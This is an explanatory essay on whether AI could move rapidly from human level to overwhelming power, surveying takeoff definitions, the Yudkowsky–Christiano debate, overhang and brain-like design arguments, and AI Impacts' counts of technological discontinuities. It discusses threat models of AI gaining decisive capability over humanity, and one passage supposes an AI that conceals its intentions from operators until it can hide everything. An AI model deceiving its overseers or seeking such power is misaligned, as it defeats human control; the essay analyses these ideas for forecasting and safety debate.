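# Could AI jump quickly from human level to overwhelming power? The plausibility of a fast takeoff

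## What is claimed when a fast takeoff is called plausible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly that level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff is too short for governments, companies and other institutions to respond while it is happening, which in practice means months or less. Many people who take the idea seriously also think a fast takeoff could give AI decisive capability, meaning enough to overcome all organised human opposition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "decisive strategic advantage" is the same idea applied to any actor, whether a state, a company or a machine.

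A takeoff has no precise start or end. Researchers call the end point superintelligence, which *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) describes as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. The paper also suggests that if AI progress keeps accelerating over the coming years, the arrival of human-level AGI may not stand out as a single transformative step. Any estimate of the takeoff's length would then depend on when one starts counting.

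The length of a takeoff determines what people can do about it, as Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on a debate described below. In a slow takeoff, everyone can see that something enormous is under way, researchers can test systems slightly below human level and learn from the failures, and governments have time to get involved. In a fast one, safety techniques have to be developed beforehand, without trial and error on the relevant kind of system, and whoever holds the first such system has far more control over what follows.

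### Speed, discontinuity and concentration

The claim that a takeoff would be fast is often combined with two others, that it would be discontinuous and that it would be concentrated. Speed refers only to how long the takeoff lasts. A takeoff is discontinuous if some measured quantity advances in a single step by as much as it would have in many years at the earlier rate. It is concentrated if one system or project gets far ahead of everyone else.

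Progress can follow a smooth curve, with no jump, and still be fast. Alexander's example is an AI whose "effective IQ" triples every year. In the year when it climbs from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about gains on some benchmark. In the year when it climbs from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth factor is the same in both years, and on a logarithmic scale the whole history is a straight line. IQ can't really be tripled, but the arithmetic holds for any quantity that grows by a constant factor *m* each year, so the time to go from level A to level B is log(B/A) / log(*m*) years. With *m* = 3, going from 100 to 200 takes less than eight months. The AI passes through the human range quickly because that range is narrow compared with a year's growth.

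The other combinations are just as coherent. A new training method might take AI from clumsy to competent overnight, and AI might then need thirty years to reach superintelligence. That would be a discontinuity followed by a slow takeoff. Five laboratories might race through the human range within weeks of each other, which would be fast without being concentrated. A single firm with a monopoly on the best chips might pull away from its rivals over two decades. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that speed and concentration are connected, since a faster pace widens the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). But this is only a tendency, and it weakens if rivals can quickly copy the leader.

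Distinguishing the properties prevents a common mistake in weighing evidence. If history contains few technological jumps, that is evidence against a discontinuous takeoff, but much weaker evidence against a smooth, steep one.

### Four yardsticks

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes, hours or days. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate in Bostrom's terms, though most current writers would call it fast.

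Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, measures takeoff speed by economic growth. In *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), he predicts a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is a little under 3 per cent growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins, because any year in which output doubles also lies inside four-year spans in which output doubles.

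This test measures how sharply growth accelerates, so even a perfectly smooth path can count as a slow or a fast takeoff. Suppose the growth rate itself rises by a constant factor every year. With a factor of 1.5, output roughly triples in the four years before the first one-year doubling starts, and the takeoff is slow. With a factor of 3, output grows by only about 40 per cent in those four years, and the takeoff is fast. The dividing line is a factor of about 1.9.

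Ajeya Cotra, who has long worked on AI forecasting, prefers to measure takeoff by changes that people outside AI companies would notice. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she proposes counting how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year after AI has automated their intellectual work. On the fast view, AI systems doing AI research produce vastly superhuman systems within months, while physical technology hardly changes. Those systems then need only months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On what she calls the slow view, the same process takes years because the feedback loop also has to include factories and chips. She suspects that many sceptics expect neither, and think automated science would speed up research modestly or merely keep it from stagnating.

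In the most recent definition, from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), an intelligence explosion is a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses advances which would otherwise take years into months or less. This is loose enough to cover both a twelvefold speed-up (three years of progress in three months) and a threefold one (two years in eight months). It also doesn't specify how far AI must advance, so an acceleration that delivered three years' worth of progress and then died away would qualify, even if it left AI well short of superintelligence.

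| Yardstick | What one measures | What counts as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Minutes, hours or days |
| Christiano (2018) | Growth of world output | Output doubles within one year before any complete four-year doubling |
| Cotra, Planned Obsolescence | Progress in physical technology per calendar year | Centuries of progress within months or less, once vastly superhuman AI exists |
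| Chan and colleagues (2026) | Pace of AI progress itself | Years of progress within months or less |

The same events can count as fast by one of these measures and not by another. Suppose AI goes from human level to superintelligence in eight months, and in that time makes advances that would otherwise have taken five years. Regulation and construction schedules keep output from rising much at first, but it doubles in the following year. Bostrom would call this takeoff moderate, while Chan and colleagues would call it an intelligence explosion. It is fast by Christiano's test because output doubled in one year without first doubling over four years. Cotra similarly says that in her own fast scenario, AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly throughout, while physical technology would stay nearly flat and then improve sharply.

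Two people who disagree about whether takeoff will be fast may mean different things by "fast". Someone who expects "slow" takeoff in Christiano's or Cotra's sense still expects the world to become unrecognisable within years.

### How the idea developed

The argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at building its successor. Writers now call this recursive self-improvement.

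Good's reasoning gives the direction of change but not its speed. Each generation might take longer to build than the one before, or bring a smaller gain. For that reason, Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range of cases, including those where humans still do almost all the work and those where the gains soon fizzle out. The existence of the loop is therefore weak evidence for an explosion, which depends on how strong the loop is.

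For decades, few critics engaged with the idea in detail. That changed in 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people contributing inventions over decades and no single moment of change. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would carry it to superintelligence within a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point chosen. Hanson also assumed that the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains, which now looks less likely because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading.

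Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the debate its vocabulary and brought it to a much wider public. Christiano's 2018 essay restated the gradualist case without Hanson's uploads and tied it to a falsifiable prediction. In late 2021 he and Yudkowsky debated at length, largely over whether weaker but still useful versions must come before a transformative AI. They did not reach agreement, but they were closer than their labels suggest, since Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

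By 2026 the question had moved from blogs to policy institutes and AI companies, because AI systems had begun to do a visible share of AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from the Georgetown think tank CSET, says that some observers see this as the first stage of Good's feedback loop, while others see the systems as tools comparable to modern programming languages or the digital spreadsheet.

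In a paper published on 28 September 2026 by a University of Cambridge programme on AI science and policy, Chan, Winter and 20 co-authors took a position closer to the first reading. The 22 include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern deep learning; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close*. They argue that automating AI research could trigger an explosion through software alone, because AI systems would enlarge the effective research workforce, that workforce would build better AI systems, and the cycle would repeat without waiting for new chip factories. They ask governments to gain visibility into this automation, develop ways to steer and constrain it, and prepare society for its effects.

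Chan and colleagues are less confident than some of the coverage implied. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, first reports them as saying that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, and further down that they consider one far from certain. Their paper uses "could". They call their evidence preliminary, sometimes mixed and in some cases indirect. They write that diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time might slow or stop the loop. They also state that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, though they think gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

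The list of names is some evidence, since a few of the authors can see inside companies whose records outsiders cannot inspect. It is limited evidence because, as the authors say, nobody has yet measured the missing quantities well, such as how much experimental computing power better algorithms will require. They claim that a "coherent pathway" to an explosion exists and that the present evidence is consistent with it. This is a fair statement of what "plausible" means in this debate. A person can accept it and still think, with Christiano, that a slower course is more likely.

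### The chain of steps

An intelligence explosion, even a large one, does not by definition leave anybody overpowered. To get from human-level AI to decisive capability within months, several things have to happen:

1. AI capability rises very quickly, either through a sudden jump (a discovery that makes systems far more capable at a stroke) or through a self-accelerating loop in which AI does the research that improves AI.
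2. The resulting systems work reliably on long and complex undertakings, in which a great many things can go wrong.
3. They turn knowledge into physical power, which may involve experiments, materials, factories and machines that run at their own pace.
4. One system or project gets far enough ahead that rivals with advanced AI of their own cannot check it.
5. Human defences fail, including defences that use AI.

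The jump and the loop are alternatives, so refuting one does not refute the other. The remaining steps must all hold, so refuting any one of them is enough to defeat the claim about decisive capability, however strong the case for rapid progress is.

The probability of the whole sequence is the probability of a jump or a loop, multiplied by the probability of each later step *given that the earlier ones have occurred*. The product would be 59 per cent if all five probabilities were 90 per cent, and 17 per cent if they were all 70 per cent. The condition matters because the steps are not independent. A loop needs AI that can complete research projects, so if a loop has run for months, AI has already shown a good deal of reliability. Someone who estimates each step separately from today's evidence alone and multiplies the results will tend to get a figure that is too low.

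Each step also matters on its own. Chan and colleagues' first worry is that dangerous capabilities will arrive faster than society can adapt to them. This requires rapid progress and reasonably reliable systems, but it doesn't require one party to pull far ahead of its rivals or humanity as a whole to be defeated. If only the step about a lead over rivals fails, several parties could reach vastly superhuman AI within months of one another.

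## Arguments for and against a sudden jump in capability

A sudden jump in capability could come from a better design or training method alone, without a research loop. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether this could happen near human level, starting from Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds". Yudkowsky thought a small change in design could bring an enormous change in ability, while Christiano expected a weaker version to come first.

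### Humans and chimpanzees

The best-known argument for a jump comes from human evolution.

- Premise: human and chimpanzee brains are biologically very similar, and the two lineages separated only a few million years ago.
- Premise: humans nonetheless have vastly more power over the world than chimpanzees have.
- Premise: AI designs resemble brains in this respect, so a small change can have a vast effect.
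- Conclusion: AI could go from being of little use to being extremely powerful without spending long in between.

Yudkowsky connects brains with AI by pointing out that natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes, yet humans gained a great many abilities in the process. Evolution shaped their brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but the same brains were general enough to design nuclear power plants once people had built up the knowledge. So at least one design exists that is close to a chimpanzee's but can handle a far wider range of problems.

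Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the passing on of culture. Natural selection has no foresight, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by teaching the next generation even if their group gains enormously. An optimising process can smoothly improve the quality it selects for while other qualities change abruptly. AI developers select for usefulness all along, so he expects usefulness to rise smoothly. He thinks that if someone had bred apes for useful work, something far more useful than a chimpanzee would have appeared long before anything as capable as a human.

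In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo divides Christiano's reply into two claims and doubts both. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, which would mean evolution had merely neglected this ability. Ngo gives this claim a 50 per cent chance of being true. The second is that AI developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement, and he gives it a 30 per cent chance.

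Culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human, so evolution may not have neglected it. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. On average, the skill then reaches 1/(1 − *p*) learners, counting the first one who gets it wrong. That is 10 learners if *p* is 90 per cent, 20 if it is 95 per cent and 100 if it is 99 per cent. Slightly better memory or attention could make culture far more valuable, and deliberate breeding would run into the same abrupt change. A commenter on Ngo's post objects that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still grow smoothly. Ngo accepts that the calculation isn't conclusive.

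His doubts about developers are more directly relevant to AI. Researchers can overlook a good idea for years, as when the field turned away from neural networks after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. They also leave most of the design to automatic training, and they may be unable to specify the abilities they want. They might train a system on whatever is easy to measure and hope general skills follow, as happened with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. General intelligence would then be a by-product, as it was in evolution.

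A commenter named Rohin thinks this misses Christiano's point, which is about what developers select for, not how cleverly they do it. In his view, even clumsy developers would produce fairly smooth progress as long as they kept judging systems by their usefulness. This seems largely right for companies that sell their models, since customers and testers reward useful systems even when the training signal is crude. It is less reassuring about abilities that nobody thinks to test.

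Christiano's reply depends on two claims, both of which Ngo doubts. Another reader multiplied the probabilities of the two claims, got 15 per cent, and asked why Ngo had shifted only slightly towards a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that an argument this many replies deep has left out most of the relevant considerations and may be addressing the wrong question. His caution is reasonable. If Christiano's reply fails, the remaining argument is an analogy with a single evolutionary event, which shows that such jumps are possible but gives little evidence of how likely one is in AI.

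### A missing insight

The comparison with chimpanzees suggests that intelligence might have one key ingredient. If general competence depends on a compact mechanism, and existing systems lack only that, then whoever discovers it can turn a weak system into a strong one. Yudkowsky sketches how humans might have emerged this way, when some capacity for reflection was added to the perception, store of concepts, memory for events and practised skills that chimpanzees already had. Another Astral Codex Ten essay, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, imagines an insight that turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into true intelligence.

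Robin Hanson describes the same scenario in *The Age of Em* in order to criticise it. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage. In it, a small team with an AI system and very few resources by global standards discovers a big innovation in software architecture, applies it, and quickly pulls ahead. Hanson had already disputed this scenario in the 2008 debate later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He argues that competence consists of many parts and a great deal of accumulated content, and that architecture matters much less. A good engineer knows thousands of particular things about materials, tools and past failures, and no insight into the nature of thought would supply them. One team's discovery would improve some of the parts while the rest of the world kept improving the others.

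Yudkowsky thinks later events refuted Hanson. He cites GPT-3 for its generality, along with two systems from the laboratory DeepMind. AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes far better than its predecessors. He also admits that he was wrong, because progress from 2015 to 2020 differed from Hanson's expectations even more than his own expectations did.

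GPT-3 counts against the idea that each skill needs its own purpose-built module, since one design and one training procedure handled many kinds of task. But it learned those skills from an enormous body of human writing, so Hanson was right that content matters. His reply still has a problem, because a training run can absorb content that took people centuries to produce, and a new design could learn from the same writing. The new design would still lack knowledge that people have never recorded, some of which comes only with practice.

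In a separate reply, Christiano grants that generality may be extremely valuable. If it is, designers will accept slower, more expensive systems to get it as early as possible, so the first truly general systems will be slow and weak. Yudkowsky calls this very plausible but doubts that it would slow takeoff, because an exciting early result would attract a hundred times more computing power, and even the first general system might have superhuman coding or arithmetic skills, unlike early humans.

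### Thresholds

Christiano wrote that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered with the analogy of a nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor, in which each neutron leads to *k* further neutrons on average. The chain reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if *k* is above one, so a tiny increase, from 0.999 to 1.001, can turn a dying reaction into a growing one. If each improvement also leads to further improvements in AI, a small gain in ability could push AI past a similar threshold and set off explosive growth.

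The arithmetic of a nuclear pile supports a threshold more than a sudden jump. If one neutron enters from outside in each generation, and each neutron is replaced by an average of *k* in the next, the pile holds (*k*ⁿ − 1)/(*k* − 1) neutrons after *n* generations.

| Generations | *k* = 0.999 | *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 630 | about 1,700 |
| 10,000 | about 1,000 | about 22 million |

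After a thousand generations, the two piles differ by less than a factor of three. The difference later becomes enormous, but how soon depends on how far *k* exceeds one and how long a generation lasts. A neutron generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, while a generation of AI development includes experiments and training, which can take weeks or months.

Christiano makes a similar point about AI. Human researchers already improve AI at some measurable rate, and AI will become the main source of progress once it contributes about as much as they do. That need not wait until AI can double its own capability in ten seconds. He imagines AI first making the whole field twice as productive, then doubling the speed again after perhaps six months, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all further doublings would fit into a year, so this is gradual only by comparison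 with Yudkowsky's hours or weeks. Whether the intervals would shrink depends on the returns to AI research.

Yudkowsky replies that humans went from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to building AI within about 10,000 years, an instant by evolutionary standards. Christiano answers that culture still overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast, and never had to start out infinitely faster.

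A smooth rise in ability can also cross a threshold in the environment. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that could hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to get caught, but one that could hide everything would act. Outsiders would see a sudden change in behaviour even though the AI's ability had grown steadily. This scenario requires an AI with aims its operators would oppose and the judgement to wait. It supports a jump in effects but gives no evidence of a jump in capability.

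### Overhang and the brain-like design

An overhang is a stock of chips, data or known methods that existing systems can't exploit but a better one could. If hardware becomes steadily cheaper while researchers miss an important idea, the stock grows. Once somebody has the idea, the new system can run on all that hardware at once, so a longer delay leads to a larger jump. Yudkowsky points out that engineers with a working artificial brain could build one a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips, which evolution could not do with biological brains.

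Ngo explains that the size of the jumps produced by late discoveries depends on whether computing power and insight are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, an insight matters less to people who already have plenty of computing power, so steady growth in hardware smooths out the irregular arrival of ideas. If they are complements, an insight matters more when there is more computing power to apply it to, so late discoveries produce bigger jumps.

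Better algorithms and more hardware are complements, as an example from ordinary computing shows. Suppose a method needs *n*² steps to handle *n* items, and someone finds another that needs only *n* log₂ *n*. The new method is about 100 times faster with a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster with a million. The people with the most hardware gain the most because they can attempt the largest problems.

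Ngo guesses, though he says he is very uncertain, that AI research has moved from substitutes for computing power towards complements to it. Researchers used to build a lot of knowledge about each task into their programs, which saved computing power. They now rely more on general methods that improve as computing power grows.

Christiano replies that the size of a jump depends on when people build the first version of a technology. He thinks they have so far built AI systems somewhat before those systems would have been a very big deal, and then improved them. Competition also leaves less potential unused. But he accepts that people could choose to create an overhang. He thinks a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day started doing so.

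The fullest recent case for a jump comes from Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, and it combines a missing insight with an overhang. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects AGI to come from a different kind of AI than large language models (LLMs), the systems trained on huge quantities of text that power current chatbots. His argument has roughly this form:

- Premise: the human brain proves that a far more powerful and more compute-efficient way of learning is possible.
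- Premise: this way of learning has a fairly simple core, which researchers have yet to discover.
- Premise: for such a design, becoming useful at all is only slightly easier than becoming superintelligent.
- Conclusion: soon after somebody gets it to work, a system far beyond existing AI could appear, using very little hardware, in a world that has not prepared for it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about usefulness, which in turn depends on imitation. An LLM learns human skills by predicting human text, so even a weak one can draft a letter. A system that has to work everything out for itself lacks this head start, so it may seem to have little practical use until it can learn almost anything. By then, it might not stay near human level for long.

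One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable design. Byrnes concedes that extremely profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These show that people can miss simple ideas, but suitcase design did not have thousands of well-funded researchers working on it, as AI does. The long neglect of neural networks is a closer parallel.

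Critics have also questioned the step from a simple core to a short takeoff. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern LLMs, but developing them still took many years. The brain also looks more complex than an LLM. And developers could probably combine the new design with imitation or with LLMs, which would make early versions useful and lengthen the takeoff. Others think researchers have already made part of the discovery. Another participant in the discussion quotes the researcher Beren Millidge as saying that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

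Byrnes reports that most AI safety researchers place scenarios like his somewhere between extremely unlikely and already falsified. "Already falsified" goes too far, because steady progress in LLMs can't rule out a better learning method. That progress does reduce the surprise such a method could cause, since the world would already have capable AI and many people able to copy and adapt the new design. The possibility of hybrids seems the strongest objection to the short timescale. If a weak version of the new method can improve an existing product, developers will use it long before it can do everything by itself.

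### Why a weaker version usually comes first

Christiano's central argument for continuity is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so it usually comes first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would itself have an enormous effect on the economy and military power, so the world should be changing dramatically before the extremely powerful version exists. Astral Codex Ten supports this with British economic output, which follows a smooth curve even through the Industrial Revolution.

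If a project can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much for an AI that could merely transform it, because the investors would have made enormous profits in those six months. A similar argument applies to self-improvement. If one system can improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, Christiano expects that an earlier one could have done it in a month, and so would have taken off first.

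Yudkowsky accepts that powerful AI will have precursors, but he argues that having most of the parts of a technology does not guarantee even a small share of its effects. The first critical nuclear pile was almost critical only an hour earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none flew at a fifth of the speed of their successful plane. He knows of no company that had 95 per cent of Amazon's ideas and reached a tenth of its value, and no cryptocurrency that preceded Bitcoin by a year and handled a tenth as many transactions.

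He also expects weak effects because of regulation. Designing a vaccine can take a day, while trials and approval take far longer, so an AI that cut the design time to an hour would change little. Better AI might improve houses or aircraft, but the obstacles there are also largely legal. He therefore expects world output to stay near its trend until an AI is powerful enough to bypass human institutions.

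Christiano thinks regulation cannot block every use of AI everywhere. AI could still produce plenty of value in factories, solar panels, robots and data centres, and some jurisdictions will permit it. Ngo adds that weak AI should be more useful than a weak animal because people can supply the abilities it lacks. It can do part of a job well and still be worth paying for, whereas an animal has to manage its whole life by itself.

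Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether heavy investment makes sudden jumps less likely. Christiano attributes AlphaGo's sharp gains to a large laboratory taking over work previously done by individual programmers, and he estimates that the jump equaled only a few years of progress. He expects such jumps to become rare once the industry has spent trillions of dollars looking for them. Yudkowsky argues that a field can attract heavy investment without the money going to the right approach. Companies were already investing billions in better software, he says, when a medium-sized team using Google's chips built AlphaGo. Christiano grants that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total AI research spending jumped from $100 billion over all time to $1 trillion in a single year.

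Yudkowsky's examples show that technology doesn't always progress continuously. But they are a selection, and he concedes that histories of technology may dwell on the more interesting cases. Only a systematic count of past technologies can show how common discontinuities are. For AI, the premise most open to doubt is that a slightly worse system has nearly as large an effect. This is largely true of a system that people can use in parts and correct as they go, but much less so of a task that is worthless unless every stage succeeds.

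### What each side predicted

Christiano made several testable predictions in 2021. He expected AI to pass slowly through the human range on many tasks, investment in AI to rise rapidly, and coding assistants to improve steadily from a poor start until they greatly sped up programming. He guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model of that year, would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. He also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before any AI catastrophe.

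Yudkowsky made fewer firm predictions. He expected jumps in Codex's abilities and, if he had to bet, would have bet on jumpier revenue. But he said he shouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt forward within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He added that the decisive system might improve little on existing tests but excel at tasks few people were measuring. Christiano objected that someone who makes so few predictions in advance can't claim afterwards that events proved him right.

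Coding assistants have become more useful since then. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Liron says he returned to Byrnes because he was surprised by how capable the latest version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was. That fits Christiano's forecast of growing usefulness, though one user's surprise can't show whether the growth was smooth. Revenue is also a poor guide, because slow adoption can hide a jump in ability and competition can keep earnings well below the value produced. The prediction about world output remains open because growth is still on its earlier trend, as Yudkowsky also expected at this stage.

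A record of smooth progress would favour Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's, but only moderately, because Yudkowsky's view puts the jump at the very end and so is largely compatible with smooth progress before it. Suppose, for illustration, that smooth progress up to now had a probability of 90 per cent on Christiano's view and 60 per cent on Yudkowsky's. Someone who began with even odds should then move to 60–40 in Christiano's favour.

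### How the answer depends on the way AGI is built

Most of these arguments for a jump become weaker if AGI grows out of LLMs through heavy spending and many small improvements. In that case, each new model is only slightly better than one already in commercial use, customers keep selecting for usefulness, and competitors explore the same path. The chimpanzee argument would still have some force if training on easily measured tasks suddenly produced an ability that nobody had been selecting for. Hanson's emphasis on content would also apply, especially to work that people have not written down.

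If AGI needs a new design, the missing-insight and overhang arguments become much stronger. The billions already spent on LLMs would do less to prevent a surprise, and the data centres they paid for would be part of the overhang. Byrnes's argument depends almost entirely on AGI needing a new design that is hard to combine with the old ones.

The criticality argument depends much less on the AI's design. LLMs could cross a threshold of self-improvement just as a brain-like system could, if their contributions to AI research produced successors that could contribute even more. Design would affect the pace, because a system that can test an idea in an hour on a few chips can go through many more generations in a year than one that needs months of training in a giant data centre.

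## How often technologies and AI systems have jumped

Both sides of the debate over sudden jumps can cite dramatic cases, so the research group AI Impacts tried to count jumps systematically. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last revised substantially in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to the strength of chess programs.

### Measuring a jump in years

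The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress. Many came from readers, some of them in response to a bounty, and others came from searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. The researchers then looked for historical data on some measurable quantity in each area. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the rule for the size of a jump:

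jump in years = (new value − last value) / (earlier gain per year) − years since the last value

AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years early it arrived compared with the previous trend. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took only five, so it arrived 95 years early. If the quantity grows exponentially, the same calculation applies to its logarithm. AI Impacts counted every jump of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged it a clear break from an established trend, since a stray point in patchy data can also look like a jump.

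The search found 88 jumps, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten historical events produced all 14. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust jump.

Nuclear weapons produced one of the biggest jumps. According to Katja Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. Explosives had previously taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power, or about 500 years per doubling. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the earlier rate, based on these rounded figures. With fuller data, AI Impacts estimated in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress, or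 over 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend.

Splitting atoms releases far more energy than any chemical reaction, which accounts for most of the jump. Yudkowsky's comparison of AI with a nuclear pile is about the moment when a chain reaction starts to sustain itself, not this difference in energy.

Progress in superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, jumped and then stayed faster than before. Their record temperature had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year and stood at 35 K in 1986. The next year, a new ceramic reached 93 K, a gain that would have taken about 141 years at the old rate. The record then rose by 5.7 K a year, about 14 times as fast as before the jump, according to *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (AI Impacts). *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists 15 trends whose growth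 rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this was a quick observation. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. This jump came from smooth progress, because aircraft had been improving for 16 years but until then none could fly far enough to make the crossing non-stop. If the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had had the range, its speed of about 30 miles an hour would have put it only six years of progress ahead of ships, too little to count as a jump. Grace thinks intercontinental missiles produced a jump in the same way in 1957, and that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted it.

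### From a count to a base rate

These figures can't be read directly as the probability of a jump in AI. AI Impacts searched for jumps, so its sample is heavily skewed towards trends that contain them, and the group describes its results as a loose upper bound. Some of its data cover only short periods, which would hide jumps, but this is probably the smaller bias. The cases also overlap, since four of the ten big events come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic.

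Even without the skew, the frequency of jumps depends on how one counts them. The average trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large, robust jump each year, or 1 per cent over a decade. At that rate, if people track a hundred independent measures of AI, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will jump within a decade. One can also count by progress instead of time, and large, robust jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in the trends. This share seems the better guide for a field that progresses quickly, though the skew in the sample still makes it too high.

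Jumps may be rarer in the measures that matter most. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while all other trends averaged 0.7. For nuclear weapons, a rough comparison with TNT shows no sudden gain in explosive power per dollar. The bombs of 1946 cost about $16,800 to produce per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars and before counting most of the development costs. TNT itself cost a little over $10,000 a ton, though that price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers one possible explanation, that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about and find plenty of small ones. This would support Christiano's expectation that usefulness rises smoothly.

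A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that this kind of reasoning lets people explain away real discontinuities by picking a convenient metric and time window. The objection has some merit here, because a single aircraft could now destroy a city, whatever the cost per ton of explosive.

Only two of the 38 trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend had only two years of earlier data. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace.

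### Why a score can leap while ability grows smoothly

Many AI tests have a threshold, as flight across the Atlantic did. Suppose a task has ten steps, a mistake in any of them ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At 99 per cent per step, it completes the task 90 per cent of the time. The table shows a model whose error rate halves with every new version.

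| Version | Errors per step | Score on single steps | Score on ten-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 11% |
| 3 | 10% | 90% | 35% |
| 4 | 5% | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 78% |

The error rate halved with each version. Tests of single steps alone would still suggest that progress was slowing to a stop after version 3, while tests of whole tasks alone would show almost no success from version 1 and then a rapid rise. That rapid rise is real for anyone who needs the whole task done, so a smooth rise in ability can have abrupt effects.

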